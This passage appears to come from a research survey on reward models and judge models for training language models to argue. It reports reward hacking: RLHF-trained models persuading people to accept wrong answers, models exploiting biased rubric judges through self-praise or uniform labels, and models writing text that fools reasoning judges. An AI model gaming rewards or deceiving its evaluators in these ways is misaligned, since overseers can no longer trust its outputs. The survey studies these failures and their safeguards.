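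One experiment used a reward model's score as a proxy for human approval, and human approval as a proxy for correctness. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

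Later work casts doubt on how much of this came from RLHF itself. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the original experiments and found that it had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never received the story. When they reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

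They then supplied the full stories, switched to a model that could read them, and let it reason step by step. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. They tried this in only one of the three original settings and didn't repeat the human study. When they removed the full stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was considerably lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the set-up.

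Wen and colleagues reply that many developers cut texts short in training, and that people with little time can't check a long article either. The experiment is weak evidence about RLHF in general, but it illustrates training with a reward model that has no access to the evidence. The model and the reward model usually couldn't distinguish true arguments from false ones, so training could do little more than make the arguments sound more convincing.

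### A model that judges its own moral arguments

The most direct test of argument quality as a reward is Google DeepMind's *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026). The researchers hypothesized that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4, which they call 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas, and used the same model to grade the arguments.

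The dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, extracted 185 dilemmas and translated each into logic. A solver then checked that a person could fulfil either of two competing duties but not both, because an easy compromise would have let the model being trained avoid the choice. Each of the 156 dilemmas that passed was paired with each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, to make 780 prompts.

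For each prompt, the training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote eight answers, each with a reasoning trace and a visible argument.
2. It compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, which took 56 judgments. In each one, it went through the fifteen dimensions from Wachsmuth's taxonomy and then named a winner for logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality.
3. Only the overall verdict counted towards the reward. If the verdict changed when the two arguments swapped places, the pair counted as a tie.
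4. A relative of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties turned the results into a strength, s, for each answer.
5. A penalty for length gave the final reward: r = s − 0.30 × (length − group's average length) / group's standard deviation of length.
6. The program compared each reward with the average of the other seven, and training made the better answers more likely.

The training signal applied only to the visible argument, to avoid putting pressure on the reasoning trace. The model's own overall preference served as a proxy for substance, and no outside source checked the premises of any argument.

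Before using the judge, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on 15,000 pairs from the IBM dataset. Among pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the 4B judge agreed with the crowd on 78.5% and the 31B judge on 80.4%. The gap is wider when all pairs are included, because the 4B judge left 33.5% unresolved and the 31B judge only 10.7%. If unresolved pairs count as coin tosses, agreement is about 69% for the 4B judge and 77% for the 31B judge.

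The 31B judge's Kendall correlations with the three Dagstuhl experts were between 0.45 and 0.47, while the experts' correlations with each other ranged from 0.43 to 0.55. By this measure, the 31B model judged about as well as another expert would. But the 4B model set the rewards, and this comparison provides little evidence of how well that model judges.

The 4B judge's good results on human arguments also didn't predict which qualities it would reward in its own arguments. On the IBM pairs, its overall verdict matched its verdict on rhetoric more often (93.7%) than its verdict on logic (82.4%), which suggested that training would reward rhetoric. On the arguments it wrote in training, the overall reward correlated most strongly with dialectic (rank correlation 0.94), followed by logic (0.68) and rhetoric (0.53).

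#### More decisive, but no wiser

The researchers compared the model's answers on its first and second passes through the dilemmas. On the second pass, the use of "must", "should" and similar words was higher by about one standard deviation. Much of this increase came with longer answers, and after accounting for length it was 0.26 standard deviations. The reward favoured these words more than any other feature in the analysis. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, while "thus" became more common. The change appeared under all five ethical theories, so the model had learned a style of writing that wasn't tied to any one theory.

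The next table shows how the model did on three tests that played no part in training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma reverses when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Reply sides with whoever tells the story, from either perspective | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Advice is indirect (model's own scoring) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing (model's own scoring) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
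| Reply accepts the user's framing (31B judge's scoring) | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's verdicts became much more stable and its advice more direct, but its judgement didn't improve. It was about as sycophantic as before, accepted the user's framing somewhat more often, and got fewer fables right. The two judge models' figures for framing differ so much that only the direction of the change is informative. The rows on reversed verdicts, siding with the storyteller, and fables are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a judge model.

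De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to use is the one the user has already supplied. If the councillor asks how to explain to selfish drivers that they must accept a lower limit, such a model might start from the assumption that the drivers are selfish. The researchers haven't tested this explanation by tracking both tendencies during training, but their experiment with prompts fits it. When they put four chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt, only 2.1% of its verdicts reversed, fewer than after training. By the model's own scoring, it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies. Even four random examples cut reversals to 4.3%, so this kind of consistency is easy to produce without better judgement.

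One further run also applied the training signal to the reasoning trace, and another used invented dilemmas instead of those from novels. Both kept nearly all of the gain in consistency but were more sycophantic than the main run, by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points respectively. Applying the signal to the reasoning trace recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points the main run had lost on fables.

#### How far the result generalises

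The researchers used one small model and trained each version only once. The confidence intervals cover variation between test items, not between training runs. No run used a fixed judge such as the 31B model, so it is unclear whether the new style came from self-judging or from rewarding argument quality in general. No run used an unrelated reward, which would have shown how much this kind of training changes the model regardless of what it rewards. No human rated the trained model's arguments, so the arguments may have improved even though the verdicts did not.

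The fable test is also a narrow measure of moral judgement, since it accepts only one moral per fable and partly tests reading. The 3.1-point drop therefore doesn't show that rewarding arguments damages moral reasoning. The experiment does show that a model can become far more consistent without becoming more accurate, which is reason enough not to treat consistency as evidence of good judgement. We don't know whether a stronger, independent judge would have produced better results, and studies of other rewards only partly answer that question.

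### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained models using rubrics written for each question. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for the councillor's question has three criteria: the answer compares the town with a similar one (weight 3), mentions journey times (weight 2) and gives another possible cause for the fall in injuries (weight 3). The chatbot's original passage would get a reward of 3/8, or 0.375.

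Now the chatbot adds, "Journeys may take longer, and other factors may have played a part," which hardly improves the argument. A lenient judge accepts this sentence for both remaining criteria and raises the reward to 1. A strict judge gives 5/8 because the sentence names no other cause.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly accepted as met by the training judge were rejected by all three members of a panel of leading models that played no part in training. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

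Some of that rise could be noise, because once a model stops improving, most newly accepted criteria result from the judge's inconsistency. But noise can't explain why the weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The weak judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often: it accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited points that the answer had only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one.

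Using a better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

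The rubrics' weighting is a likely reason for the decline. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on checking whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something undesirable. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. The rubrics mostly rewarded covering a list instead of substance. Covering a list that contains the right objections comes close to global sufficiency, but it doesn't require good answers to those objections. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline, and their panel consists of language models that may share blind spots with the judges.

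Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested causes more directly by adding a known bias to a judge:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the chosen feature, otherwise 0)

The features that earned a bonus were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. In six of eight experiments, the small model in training learned to produce the rewarded feature, and its reward kept rising while its ordinary score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

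The model found a bonus sooner when the feature it rewarded was already relatively common in successful answers. The two bonuses it found first were for features about equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers, while the two it found last were for features clearly rarer in successful ones. Six cases are too few to be sure, but the pattern makes sense, because a feature that accompanies successful answers gets reinforced along with them. A judge's reasonable-looking preference, such as one for clear headings, may therefore be easier to exploit than a bizarre one.

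### Combining several rewards

If one score is easy to exploit, a developer can combine several. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, did this for scientific argumentation. They trained small Llama models on tasks such as finding the claims in a grant abstract, deciding whether a sentence supports a claim, and replying to peer reviewers. Their reward adds up four components:

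- *Correctness*: how well the answer matches a human label or, for longer texts, the wording of a human reply.
- *Faithfulness*: whether a model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction finds the reasoning and the answer consistent.
- *Attribution*: how much of the reasoning comes from the source text.
- *Format*: whether the reasoning and the answer are in the right places.

The program then multiplies the total by a gate, so that a correct answer with very little reasoning earns less:

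gate = σ(0.2 × (length of reasoning − minimum)) × σ(8 × coverage of the source)

Here σ maps a fine-tuned encoder's output to a score between 0 and 1. Because σ levels off, extra length soon adds little to the score. The second factor is a weaker check on coverage than it appears, since it equals 0.5 even when the reasoning covers none of the source. A trace that copies sentences from the source would also score well on both attribution and coverage, whether or not those sentences support the answer.

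The researchers removed one component at a time to see what each contributed. Without the faithfulness reward, accuracy at finding claims rose from 84.75% to 99%, and all three scores for replies to reviewers improved. On evidence detection, accuracy rose from 71% to 99.5%, but F1 fell from 43.2 to 33.3. A model gets exactly those new scores if it gives every item the most common of the three labels and that label is right 99.5% of the time. The apparent improvement in evidence detection almost certainly came from the model giving every item the same label, regardless of its content.

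Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona kept the faithfulness reward because, they say, it reduces logical errors. They suspect that without it the models exploit weaknesses in the metrics. That explanation fits evidence detection well but is less convincing for finding claims, where accuracy and F1 both improved without the reward. There, the faithfulness reward may compete with correctness. Replies to reviewers are scored for substance by their word overlap with a human reply, so a better reply that makes a different point would lose marks.

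He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, also trained a model to answer peer reviewers, but had it score its own replies for persuasiveness, clarity and use of evidence. Two other parts of the reward were for correct format and good analysis of the reviewer. A fourth, added partly to prevent reward hacking, favoured replies that differed from a set of bad, formulaic ones. The trained model scored 18.3% higher than the original on their automatic measures and also did well with human raters. Persuasion was the explicit goal, so the training succeeded by their standard. The results don't show that the replies were right about the papers, because approval can rise without correctness, as it did in Wen's experiment.

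### Rewarding a critique for what it improves

A developer can judge a critique by whether it leads to a better solution instead of scoring its text. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does this for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A model receives a solution, criticises it and writes a corrected one, and the critique counts as good if the corrected answer is right.

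The CriticBench benchmark credits any critique that reaches the correct verdict on whether a solution is right or wrong. Human evaluators found that 30.1% of the critiques in a sample from the benchmark were poor. About 86% of those poor critiques (26.0% of the whole sample) had still reached the correct verdict, so they would have passed.

RealCritic scores a critique by whether the model's final answer is correct, which makes the score hard to raise with style. But a model can ignore the solution it is meant to criticise, solve the problem from scratch and attach any critique. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this. Their results still show that the final answer may reveal little about the critique. GPT-4o got 55.1% of answers right after criticising other models' solutions, and 58.6% when it solved the problems directly. OpenAI's o1-mini did better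 with critiques (65.6% against 59.3%), so the solutions may have helped it.

RealCritic is a test, and Tang and colleagues didn't train a model on its score. Using the score as a reward would give a model more incentive to take the same shortcut. A developer could make the shortcut less useful by giving the critique to a second, weaker model and rewarding the critic only for how much the critique improves that model's performance. The critic could still include the answer in the critique, so the developer would have to check for that too.

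This reward also needs an answer key. The speed limit argument has none, so a developer would need another judge to decide whether the revised argument was better than the first, and that judge could have all the usual biases. The developer could at least have the judge check something narrower, such as whether the new version deals with the junctions.

### Which safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is to use a stronger judge during training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the loss in overall quality, as rated by the panel without rubrics, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones. The main obstacle is cost, because a judge has to grade every answer at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with GPT-4o-mini because their stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 20 times as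 much.

The stronger judge scored the model every 20 steps on questions from outside the training set. On medical questions, its score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Strictness alone could not explain why one score fell while the other rose, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout.

Yang and colleagues also tested a simple change to the reward. At each step, they dropped a random part of each rubric, so that no criterion counted toward the reward every time. The table shows the scores the stronger judge gave an eight-billion-parameter model on scientific questions.

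| Share of criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria recovered up to 7 points, but every version still declined after its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given 67.5, about 10 points more than the best late average among runs that dropped criteria. The periodic check would therefore have helped more than the change to the reward, provided the developer acted on it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

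Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to decide when to stop training that doesn't need an outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has stopped learning to follow the rubric. In each run, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The measure can't reveal faults in the rubric, because the rubric is its standard.

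A separate judge is a safeguard only while the model can't fool it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. Some gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap between the two kinds in how well they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B, but they had very different effects as rewards. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges soon showed ordinary reward hacking, in which their rewards rose while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Models trained with the reasoning judges got high scores from both those judges and GPT-OSS-120B.

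When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had succeeded by learning to write text that deceived the judge. The same kind of text also deceived GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. In a creative writing test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash this way. Agreement on a fixed set of answers had predicted neither outcome.

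Tests with known outcomes are harder to exploit in this way. The fables and the reversed dilemmas gave De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues their clearest evidence, because neither depended on a judge's opinion of the arguments. Such tests detect a problem but don't prevent it, and they cover only questions that have answers. Developers also have to keep them out of the reward, or models will learn to exploit them too.

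The length penalty in the DeepMind study partly worked. Without it, the judge's preferences would have given an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations. The penalty reduced this to −0.04. Yet the visible arguments grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training. The penalty compares each answer only with the other seven, so if all eight become 100 words longer, none is penalized for the increase. A fixed word limit, or a penalty relative to the length before training, would take that growth into account.

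New expert labels on the model's current answers would address the weakness in the selection example most directly, because researchers could use them to check how well the score tracks substance in those answers. None of these experiments measured the effect of adding such labels. Mahmoud and colleagues name updating the rubrics during training as a next step. The DeepMind judge changed at every step because it was the model being trained, but it received no new human ratings. By the end of training, its verdict depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5% of the IBM pairs, up from 29.9%.

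An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique. The fine-tuned conceptual judge's longest training run used 262 rated critiques, so rating that many new ones would take one expert roughly 22 to 66 hours. This work would have to be repeated each time the model's arguments had changed enough to require fresh labels.
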